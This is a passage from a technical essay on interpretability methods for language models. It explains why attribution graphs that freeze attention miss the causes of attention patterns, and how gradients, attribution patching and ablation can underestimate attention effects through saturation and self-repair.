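where a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder vector, g_t is the target's encoder vector, and A(q,k) is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Suppose that a_s is 3 and the last factor is 2. With an attention weight of 0.5, the edge is 3, and with a weight of 0.1 it would be 0.6. The weight scales the edge, but the graph contains nothing to explain why it was 0.5.

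Several routes usually connect two nodes, through different heads or along the residual stream, and the edge is the sum over all of them. A feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues compute these edges by running a backward pass from the target, as they would for a gradient, but blocking it at the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the MLP outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

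Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already treated attention this way. They wanted connections between features that hold for every text. Within one position, the contribution of an earlier-layer feature to a later-layer one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. Between positions, the formula also includes an attention weight, which changes from text to text and which the method takes as given.

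### An argument in four steps

The reason for the omission can be set out as an argument:

1. An exact division of an output into separate contributions requires linear interactions.
2. An attention head is linear only when its pattern is fixed.
3. A fixed pattern has no causes in the graph.
4. In attention-driven behaviour, the cause of the pattern is what needs explaining.

It follows that, for attention-driven behaviour, the graph leaves out what needs explaining.

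For example, in the four-token text "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt", the previous-token head records "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". The induction head matches this record with the last token and gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.999. The table shows how much each part contributes to the logit of "Sally" when attention is frozen, and how far the logit drops if we remove that part and let the model recompute its attention weights.

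| Part | Contribution with frozen attention | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| First "Aunt" | 0 | 3.745 |
| "Sally" | 4.995 | 4.995 |
| "smiled" | 0 | 0 |
| Last "Aunt" | 0 | 3.745 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 3.745 |

With frozen attention, "Sally" receives credit for the whole logit. The previous-token head receives none, because its record affects this logit only through the induction head's keys. The two copies of "Aunt" also receive none. A model that always attended to the second token, whatever the text, would produce the same graph for this logit.

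The example has no MLP layers, so it needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction errors. The contributions add up exactly to the logit. Faulty features therefore cannot be the cause of the omission.

### How far the premises hold

The premise about linear interactions is too strong. Removing each of the four tokens separately lowers the logit by amounts that add up to 12.485, although the full logit is 4.995. The full logit depends on "Sally" and both copies of "Aunt" at once, so the separate removals count part of the same effect several times. Linear interactions prevent this overcounting, but there are other ways to obtain contributions that add up to the logit.

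Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the effect of adding a token over every possible order of adding the tokens. Here they give about 2.50 to "Sally", about 1.25 to each "Aunt" and nothing to "smiled". These values sum exactly to the logit and credit the tokens that direct attention, without freezing anything. But they depend on what we count as the absence of a token, and calculating them exactly for n parts can take 2^n runs of the model. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features at each position, which makes an exact calculation infeasible. Linearity is therefore a practical requirement for a graph of this size. It also makes a node's contribution to the next feature independent of which other nodes are active.

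The premise that attention heads are not linear is more secure, because they would not be linear even without softmax. Doubling every number in the residual stream would then multiply the scores by four and the values by two, making the output eight times as large. A gradient taken through softmax gives a linear approximation, but only for small changes, and the resulting contributions need not add up to the output.

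Freezing the attention pattern loses nothing when a head attends purely by position, because the tokens do not affect the pattern. The previous-token head in the example is such a head. The loss occurs at the induction head, where the pattern depends on the tokens.

A fixed attention pattern has no causes in the graph because the backward pass through it is blocked. Still, the attention weights are factors in the edges, so comparing two graphs can reveal that attention has changed. If "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt", the edge from "Sally" to its logit falls from 4.995 to 1.25, although the token "Sally" is the same. A researcher could infer that the model now attends less to "Sally". But neither graph has an edge from the first word to this logit, so the researcher would need another method to find out that the first word caused the change.

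Whether the cause of the attention pattern needs explaining depends on the comparison. The graph can explain why the model predicted "Sally" rather than another name in the same place, but not why it copied from position 2 rather than position 3.

### Which methods the argument covers

The conclusion applies to any method that holds attention patterns fixed, with or without transcoders. One such method, direct logit attribution, multiplies each component's output by the unembedding to measure how much it adds directly to a logit. In the example, it attributes 4.995 to the induction head and nothing to the previous-token head. Methods that trace information only through value vectors have the same limit, because they follow what a head moves and treat its attention weights as given.

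The conclusion does not apply to patching or ablation if the model recomputes its attention after the change. Removing the previous-token head and recomputing attention reveals the head's effect of 3.745. A full gradient, which passes through softmax, also attributes some of the effect to the head. These methods have their own errors, but they do not exclude the keys and queries from the start.

A method's name does not always show which group it belongs to. An ablation that keeps the original attention patterns fixed, for example, would again give the previous-token head an effect of zero. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the patterns fixed when they test their graphs by changing features. They note that such a test is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The test is mainly useful for checking longer chains, in which one feature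 activates a second and the second activates a third.

### Two prompts on which the graphs failed

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which the frozen attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless", and they describe two. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the logit itself. On this account, the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier. The explanation leaves out "Aunt", the word that distinguishes this name from any other word in the text.

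Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result could be seen as a step backwards, because earlier work on two-layer models had already explained how an induction head finds its target. That work relied on multiplying out the weights of a model with no MLP layers, so the comparison is not quite even. But the earlier work does show that the missing information is in the model and that a different method can recover it, at least in a small model.

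The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answers "B". In the graph, this output depends mainly on a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and on a direct path from the letter itself. The graph does not explain how the model selected the option with the correct date. If 1945 had been option C, we would expect a graph of much the same form, with "C" in place of "B".

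This failure is more serious for the method, because researchers can guess the mechanism behind "Aunt Sally" without a graph but have no ready explanation for the multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand, and found three features active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Changing these features showed that they were important to the model's choice. The researchers therefore suspected that the last position attends to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active and gets the option's letter from them.

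They also considered another explanation for the direct path from the letter. The model might mark "B", "1945" and the tokens around them with a shared label, then use the label to attend straight back to the letter. The graph could not distinguish between these explanations, because they differ in what the queries and keys match, which the graph does not show. Kamath and colleagues later returned to both prompts with a method that splits attention scores into contributions from features.

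A smaller gap appears in the example that Ameisen and colleagues use to introduce the method. The model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it answers "DAG". The graph traces each letter of the answer to its word. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer, although the model must account for the N already in the text. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where the model attends. They did not test this, but it suggests that even a graph that explains an answer well can miss a word's main effect.

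### What the quarter of successful prompts does and does not measure

Lindsey and colleagues say their success rate, about a quarter of prompts, is difficult to quantify, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. Attention did not necessarily cause the failures on the other three quarters. Lindsey and colleagues do not divide those failures by cause, and Ameisen and colleagues describe several problems besides attention.

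Reconstruction errors can hide a computation completely. In one example, a user asks for malware that searches for passwords, but writes the request with scrambled capitals and letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens are errors, so researchers cannot trace where the refusal features came from.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature may matter because something has suppressed it. For example, features for known people and places suppress features that lead the model to say it cannot answer. To understand why a model invents an answer, a researcher may need to know why those suppressed features were inactive, but by default the graph does not show them.

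A single concept can also be divided among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, which takes time and can lose information. Finally, some graphs are too complicated to explain clearly.

Better dictionaries could reduce the reconstruction errors and perhaps the splitting of concepts, but even a perfect transcoder would not fix the two failures on attention. The estimate of one quarter is therefore weak evidence of how often attention is the obstacle, and we have no published figure for that.

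### Edges that add several heads together

Attribution graphs lose information by freezing attention, and they lose more because a single edge between two positions can sum the effects of several heads. Suppose one head copies "Sally" and adds 6 to the logit for "Sally", while another suppresses repeated words and subtracts 1. The edge is 5, and the graph does not show that two heads with opposite effects produced it. If the heads added 5 and subtracted 5, the edge would be zero and pruning would remove it, although removing either head alone would change the logit by 5.

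Heads can also act in chains, where one head moves information to an intermediate position and a head in a later layer moves it from there to the target. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. If each layer has 12 heads and a residual connection, there are 13 choices per layer and about 138 billion sequences of choices across ten layers, without counting the different intermediate positions. A cross-layer transcoder does not solve the problem, because its features can also be many layers apart.

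The sum is easy to compute because a backward pass adds up all the routes without listing them, but recovering the individual terms is much harder. Anyone who wants to repair the graph by studying attention separately therefore can't tell from the graph which heads' queries and keys to examine.

In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). The original graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but it doesn't show which attention heads carry them. Researchers suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they could not confirm this from the graph or use it to explain why such heads would be active in a sentence about opposites and not in every sentence with the word "petit". Kamath and colleagues therefore changed how the graph is built so that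 each edge passes through at most one layer of heads, which lets them calculate every head's share of the edge.

### Why the usual checks do not detect the omission

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt because it uses the attention patterns recorded from the original. The outputs would therefore match even without any explanation of how the original model arrived at those patterns.

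Ameisen and colleagues also calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from identified sources rather than from error nodes. One graph they built with a 10-million-feature transcoder scored 0.80. The missing 0.20 reflects transcoder errors, not attention. The graph for the four-token example has no error nodes, so its score would be 1, even though it omits the previous-token head.

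In another check, they made the same change to the activations of the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The agreement worsened over further layers. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so a feature that acts only by redirecting attention would have no effect in either, and the comparison would show perfect agreement.

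These checks help find faults in the transcoder, as Ameisen and colleagues intended. To detect missing attention effects, researchers could make the same change in the original model twice, once with frozen attention patterns and once with recomputed ones. The difference between the results would measure how much of the effect depends on attention.

### The case for freezing attention

Freezing attention splits a difficult problem into two parts. A researcher first works out what the model does given its attention patterns, and then asks why it has those patterns. Elhage and colleagues recommended this division for attention-only models, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the way to solve the second part is still to study the QK circuits.

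The first part is valuable on its own. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, much of what is interesting is how features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and the graph can show this without explaining any attention pattern. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. The researcher still needs further experiments to confirm that picture.

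Freezing also keeps the calculation manageable. The computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, but an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each position. With a hundred active features per position, a single score has 10,000 such pairs. In a prompt of 20 tokens, there are 210 ways to pair a query position with itself or an earlier position, so one head would require about 2.1 million terms. Most of these may be too small to matter, but a researcher would need some way to find the rest.

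Patching avoids the restriction on attention, but Ameisen and colleagues object that it needs a new run of the model for each step and generally does not produce linear edge weights. Researchers also have to choose what to change before they run a patching experiment, whereas a graph can point them to possible connections they had not thought of testing.

These are good reasons to begin with frozen attention, but none of them shows that the attention patterns are unimportant. The approach becomes misleading when researchers stop there and treat the resulting graph as an explanation of the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that a safety audit using their current method would very likely miss computation relevant to safety, so an audit that finds no problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

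### Frozen attention in later work

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind soon replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe in a joint account of the results. Much of the later work still keeps attention patterns frozen.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats attention patterns as fixed when calculating direct effects, and states that these effects are exact but leave out a feature's impact on the patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same simplification in models that process both images and text.

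*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates an image from a written prompt by gradually removing noise. The model's attention layers move information between positions for parts of the image and positions for tokens of the prompt. The paper replaces the MLP layers with transcoders but uses the attention weights recorded for the input. An edge can therefore show that a feature on a prompt token contributed to a feature in part of the image, but not why that part attended to that token.

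This could matter for one of the problems Mazur and colleagues examine, in which a colour spreads to the wrong object. Suppose a prompt asks for a red car beside a blue house, and the car comes out blue. A graph might trace the colour back to the word "blue". If the car's part of the image mistakenly attended to "blue" instead of "red", the graph would include the result of that mistake but not its cause.

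In their experiments, the researchers rescale a feature while the model generates an image and let the attention layers run as usual, so the change can redirect attention, an effect their graphs leave out. In several tests, annotators compared the images without knowing which ones had been altered, and features chosen with the help of a graph were more effective than features chosen by simpler methods. This is good evidence that the graphs help to find influential features, but weaker evidence that the features work through the edges in the graph, because part of their effect may come through attention.

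Some recent graphs don't have this limit. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, supports graphs by the research group OpenMOSS for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. OpenMOSS replaces both the attention layers and the MLP layers with interpretable components. Its graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows which features, individually or in pairs, contributed to its attention scores.

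## Why gradients and ablations can underestimate attention

Unlike methods that freeze attention, gradients and ablations can give credit to the components that direct attention, but they sometimes give far too little. In "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt", removing the previous-token head lowers the logit of "Sally" by 3.745, while a gradient that passes through softmax predicts a drop of only 0.04. Ablation captures the effect in this case, but it can underestimate a component's contribution when another part of the model compensates for its removal.

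### From activation patching to attribution patching

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Researchers can trace the information about this word by patching the residual stream from the original prompt into the altered run, one layer and position at a time, and checking whether the answer returns to "Mary". Patching restores the answer when applied at the changed name in early layers and at the last token in later layers, with the switch around layers 7 and 8.

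Wang and colleagues had identified the heads responsible. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") in layers 7 and 8 move this information to the last token, where it makes later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Each patch needs a new run of the model, which is expensive when there are many components to test. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a linear estimate that replaces the separate runs. Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a′ its activation in the altered run, and M the measure of the output. Activation patching finds the real change, M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates it as

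(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

which is the size of the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of M at the starting point. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from a to a′.

One backward pass gives the slopes for all activations, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for all the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. In his experience, the estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

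### Why the slope almost vanishes

The slope of softmax has a simple form. If s_j is the score of position j and A_i is the weight of position i, then

∂A_i/∂s_j = A_i (1[i=j] − A_j),

where 1[i=j] is 1 if i and j are the same position and 0 otherwise. A position's weight therefore responds to its own score with slope A_j(1 − A_j). The slope is steepest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half, and it approaches zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. At both ends, softmax is saturated.

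In the four-token text, "Sally" has an attention weight of 0.999, so the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.0010. The head copies with strength 5, and the match adds 8 points to the score. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing the match lowers the logit by 5 × 0.0010 × 8 = 0.04. Removing it actually lowers the weight from 0.999 to 0.25 and the logit by 3.745. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 90 because the original weight is so close to 1 that the slope there is almost zero.

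The same problem affects positions that get almost no attention. If the score of "smiled" rose from 0 to 8, its logit would rise by 2.50, but the slope predicts a rise of 0.013.

Gradients can also overestimate an effect. Nanda's version uses the slope in the altered run to estimate how much the original activation would restore. If all four weights start at 1/4, the slope is 0.1875 and the predicted gain is 7.5, twice the real gain. Overestimates do less harm in practice, because researchers usually check the components with the highest estimates by exact patching but may never check one with an estimate near zero.

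To see the effect on the output, let g_i be the increase in M for each unit of weight on position i. Adding up the effects of s_j on all the weights gives

∂M/∂s_j = A_j (g_j − Σ_i A_i g_i).

The sum is the average of g under the current attention weights. The slope is close to zero if position j has almost no weight. It is also close to zero if j has almost all the weight, because the average is then nearly g_j, or if several positions share the weight and have nearly the same g. Exact ablation also fails in this last case.

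### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) identified saturation as a major reason why attribution patching misses important components. To estimate the effect of changing a head's query or key, their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the altered query or key and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

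In the four-token text, the correction gives the exact answer. With the altered key at "Sally", the recomputed weight is 0.25, and the change in weight times the copying strength is −0.749 × 5 = −3.745. But the correction applies only to the head's own queries and keys. The previous-token head supplies the key, and the estimate for its output still relies on an ordinary gradient through the softmax, so it stays at 0.04. A researcher would learn that the key at "Sally" matters, but not which earlier head put the information there.

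AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose that a component raises M by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues introduce GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the layer responsible for the indirect effect is blocked, the two parts no longer cancel.

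They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the most important components. Ordinary attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and AtP* improved on it. On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention components in the largest model came from recomputing the softmax. Many of the queries and keys that ordinary attribution patching had missed changed the attention weights a lot, which supports the diagnosis.

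The evidence for cancellation is thinner. GradDrop recovered three neurons in particular. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected under cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. When the goal was to find only 90% of the important components, the remaining misses mattered much less, so the failures affect a minority of components. Kramár and colleagues measured how well the methods rank components, not how close the estimated effect sizes are to the real ones.

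### A second-order correction

A more general remedy is to estimate how the slope changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, so there is no need to calculate all of H. The correction takes about three times as long to compute as a single backward pass.

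The same term gives a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|),

which compares the correction with the estimate it corrects. A score near zero suggests that the first-order estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the correction could change its size or even its sign. If the change is too large for one correction, the path from a to a′ can be divided into K equal steps, with a new slope and a new correction at each. In theory, this reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

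Applied to the four-token text, these methods give the following estimates of how far the logit of "Sally" falls when the match disappears.

| Method | Estimated drop |
|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0.04 |
| One second-order correction | 0.20 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 3.93 |
| Recomputed softmax | 3.745 |
| Real drop | 3.745 |

The reliability score is 4.0, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. A single correction still misses about 95% of the effect, because near saturation the curvature of softmax is almost as small as its slope. Five steps bring the estimate within 5% of the true effect, because the later steps start where softmax is no longer flat.

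Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
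| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on indirect objects in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On facts, at least about four fifths of the original error remains after five steps. In the altered prompts for facts, a random word replaced the original one, which may cause larger and less regular changes than swapping two names.

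Zhang and Wang describe one layer 4 head in GPT-2 small as a duplicate-token head. It ranked 7th by its real effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The score is less selective in general. At a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had an error that large.

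Integrated gradients is an older method that averages the slope over several points between a and a′. In seven of nine comparisons, it was about as accurate as the five-step correction for the same amount of compute. Zhang and Wang argue that only their correction is practical for models with 8 billion parameters or more. But by their own count, five steps take as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten points, so only the single correction has a clear advantage at that size.

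They conclude that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that corrections based on the component's own curvature are therefore inadequate. This is compatible with the diagnosis of saturation, because the induction head's softmax is part of the network after the previous-token head. Their evidence against local corrections comes from the curvature of MLP neurons, and they left AtP* out of their comparison, so they have not shown that recomputing the softmax is inadequate for queries and keys.

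### What a sum over positions hides

Even accurate estimates can mislead when researchers add them up. Edge attribution patching applies the linear estimate to connections between components and usually sums each connection's score over all token positions. If a connection scores +4 at one position and −4 at another, the sum is zero. A connection that contributes 0.1 at each of 100 positions totals 10 and outranks one that contributes 8 at a single position. Being outranked this way is a particular risk for induction, since a head may matter only at the few tokens that continue a repeated phrase.

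*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by comparing the top 1% of connections under different ways of adding up the scores. Cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the list, and favouring many small effects over one large effect changed 17.5%. Using the same method on different parts of the data changed only about 4%.

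Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position. A head at one position has three connections to each earlier position it can attend to, through the query, the key and the value. The method replaces one of these vectors, recomputes the head's output exactly, including the softmax, and uses a linear estimate for the effect on later computation. Like AtP*, it therefore avoids saturation in the head under study. It also shows which earlier position the effect came from, so in the four-token text it would assign the 3.745 to the key at "Sally".

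On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

Positions are hard to compare when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject", by hand or with a language model, and match the spans across prompts. But they still sum the signed scores within each span, so opposite effects on two of its tokens can cancel.

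### When exact ablation misleads

Suppose the text is "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt Sally waved Aunt". Both copies of "Sally" follow an "Aunt", so each gets about half the attention. If we remove the match at the first copy and recompute the attention weights, nearly all the weight moves to the second copy, and the logit of "Sally" falls by 0.004. Removing only the match at the second copy has the same effect. Removing both lowers the logit by 3.57, so the two single ablations, though each is exact, wrongly suggest that neither match matters.

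Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They searched for it among the most influential attention weights of several language models and found cases in every input. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset, though the exact numbers depend on thresholds they chose for illustration.

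Other heads can also compensate for a removed head. When researchers removed the name movers from the indirect object circuit, heads in later layers began to copy the name instead. The researchers called these backup name movers and at first thought they were a separate kind of head. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed. On the indirect object task, the backup heads started copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers usually cancel it before it reaches the backup heads.

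Rushing and Nanda measure compensation in general by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

They found such self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit even rose after the ablation.

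Layer normalisation causes some of the repair, without any other head responding. It divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The logit loses the 0.5, but the other 14.5 grows by 0.29, so the logit falls by only 0.21. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, this rescaling offset about 30% of the direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda consider rough.

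MLP neurons account for another part. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by 0.3. It's debatable whether the ablation underestimates anything here, because the head's total effect is 0.3, and its direct effect of 1.0 leaves out what the head causes later.

Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in this way, but their evidence is anecdotal. Redundancy can also occur without any head changing its behaviour. For example, token induction heads and concept induction heads can each copy ordinary English words without the other.

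### Which errors a better estimate can repair

Saturation and the cancellation that GradDrop targets are approximation errors, so exact patching of the same component avoids them. The corrections differ mainly in how closely they match exact patching and how much compute they need. Adding up results across positions also loses information, but researchers can avoid this by reporting each position separately.

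Redundant positions and backup heads are properties of the model, so even exact patching of one component shows a small effect, because the model can do without that component. The effect of layer normalisation comes partly from the model, which rescales the residual stream as part of its normal working, and partly from the method, because an ablation can shorten the stream more than any real text would. Researchers can reduce this effect by holding the normalisation factor fixed or by replacing a head's output with one from another text instead of zero.

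To detect redundancy, researchers have to change several components together. Edin and colleagues try to estimate these joint effects with a modified gradient. During the backward pass, they halve the attention scores before computing the slope of softmax. This spreads attention more evenly, including to positions with different content, so the slope no longer vanishes. They also hold layer normalisation fixed and divide gradients by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. They tested the method on a benchmark that measures how well a selected circuit preserves the model's behaviour. It scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method they could compare on every task and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching.

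Zhang and Wang found that the same method was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. They compared its estimates with the effect of patching each head alone, and a method that estimates joint effects should score badly on that comparison when heads are redundant. The benchmark result is also only limited evidence for the softmax change. When Edin and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time in a related task, removing the softmax change usually worsened the results least and sometimes improved them.

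Exact joint ablation avoids these approximations, but the compute it requires grows quickly with the size of the groups tested. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A researcher who tests only pairs will miss a function that any one of three heads can perform on its own.

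## Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

Attribution graphs failed on "Aunt Sally" and on the multiple-choice question because they left out why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs by splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. They call the result QK attribution. Earlier researchers had calculated such contributions for heads in the indirect object circuit, but they already knew from manual work which heads mattered there. The new method also finds the heads responsible for any edge in a graph.

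### Multiplying out the score

The method starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at the head's input. The autoencoder has learned feature directions f_1, f_2 and so on, and it rewrites the vector at the query position as

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + ε_q.

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at that position, b is a bias that the autoencoder adds at every position, and ε_q is the error, the part of the vector that the features fail to rebuild. The vector at the key position is x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + ε_k, with its own activations c_j and its own error. Without the division by √d, the attention score is then

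x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j f_iᵀ W_QK f_j
+ Σ_i a_i f_iᵀ W_QK b + Σ_j c_j bᵀ W_QK f_j + bᵀ W_QK b
+ all terms that contain ε_q or ε_k.

The first line contains the pairs of features. Each pair contributes the product of its two activations, which depend on the text, multiplied by f_iᵀ W_QK f_j, which depends only on the trained weights. The second line contains the terms with a bias. For example, if c_j bᵀ W_QK f_j is large, the head tends to attend to feature j whatever the query is. If the model normalises the residual stream before the attention layer, the researchers treat the normalisation as a linear step and apply it to the feature directions first.

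At this stage the terms add up exactly to the score, but there are many of them. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs of features plus 404 terms that involve a bias or an error, and 203 of those 404 involve an error. Researchers also cannot label every possible pair in advance. Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of 10 million features for the same model, which allows 100 trillion pairs.

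Kamath and colleagues therefore sort the terms of one score by size and read the top of the list, with a description next to each feature. This works well when a few pairs dominate, but less well when the dictionary has split a concept into many similar features. If ten features share the meaning "first name" at the query and ten share it at the key, a contribution of 6 becomes 100 terms of about 0.06 each, and none may stand out. The interface can also add up all the pairs that share a feature. This partly solves the problem, but the sum can hide positive and negative terms that cancel.

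### Finding the heads behind an edge

A list of pairs explains one score of one head, so a researcher first needs to know which head to examine. The original graphs don't show this, because each edge can add up a huge number of routes through heads in many layers. Kamath and colleagues solve this by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing, so that every edge connects features in adjacent layers. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but a chain of heads from different layers becomes a series of edges with features in between.

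An edge now has three parts, which pass through the attention heads, the MLP layer and the residual connection. The attention part is a sum over the heads of one layer, and each head's share is its head loading:

a_s × a_t × A(q,k) × f_tᵀ W_OV f_s,

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, f_s and f_t are their directions, and A(q,k) is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Suppose that a_s is 3 and a_t is 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a last factor of 2 has a loading of 10.8. Another head, with a weight of 0.1 and a last factor of 5, has a loading of 3. The first head carries most of the edge, so its attention score is the one to explain.

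The formula differs from the one for the original graphs, which used the target's encoder vector. A transcoder's encoder computes the feature in the replacement model, so it is part of the mechanism under study. An autoencoder's encoder is not part of that mechanism, and the researchers use it only to identify active features.

Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of placing features at every layer. The first trains multi-token transcoders to replace the attention layers. The transcoders' features travel through combinations of the original heads. The second trains autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) had used such autoencoders to study the indirect object circuit and to distinguish induction heads that match long sequences from those that match short ones. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated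 the attributions, so Kamath and colleagues chose the third, which trains autoencoders on the residual stream.

This choice has a drawback, because the graph no longer replaces the MLP layers with transcoders. One feature's effect on the next now passes through the real MLP neurons, which are nonlinear, and the researchers estimate it with a gradient. Consider a neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If feature A contributes 3 to the input and feature B contributes −2, the output is 1. The gradient estimate of A's effect is 3, although removing A would lower the output only from 1 to 0. If A contributes 1 on another prompt and B still contributes −2, the input is −1. The output and the gradient are then zero, so the estimated effect of both features is zero, even though B is the reason the neuron is inactive.

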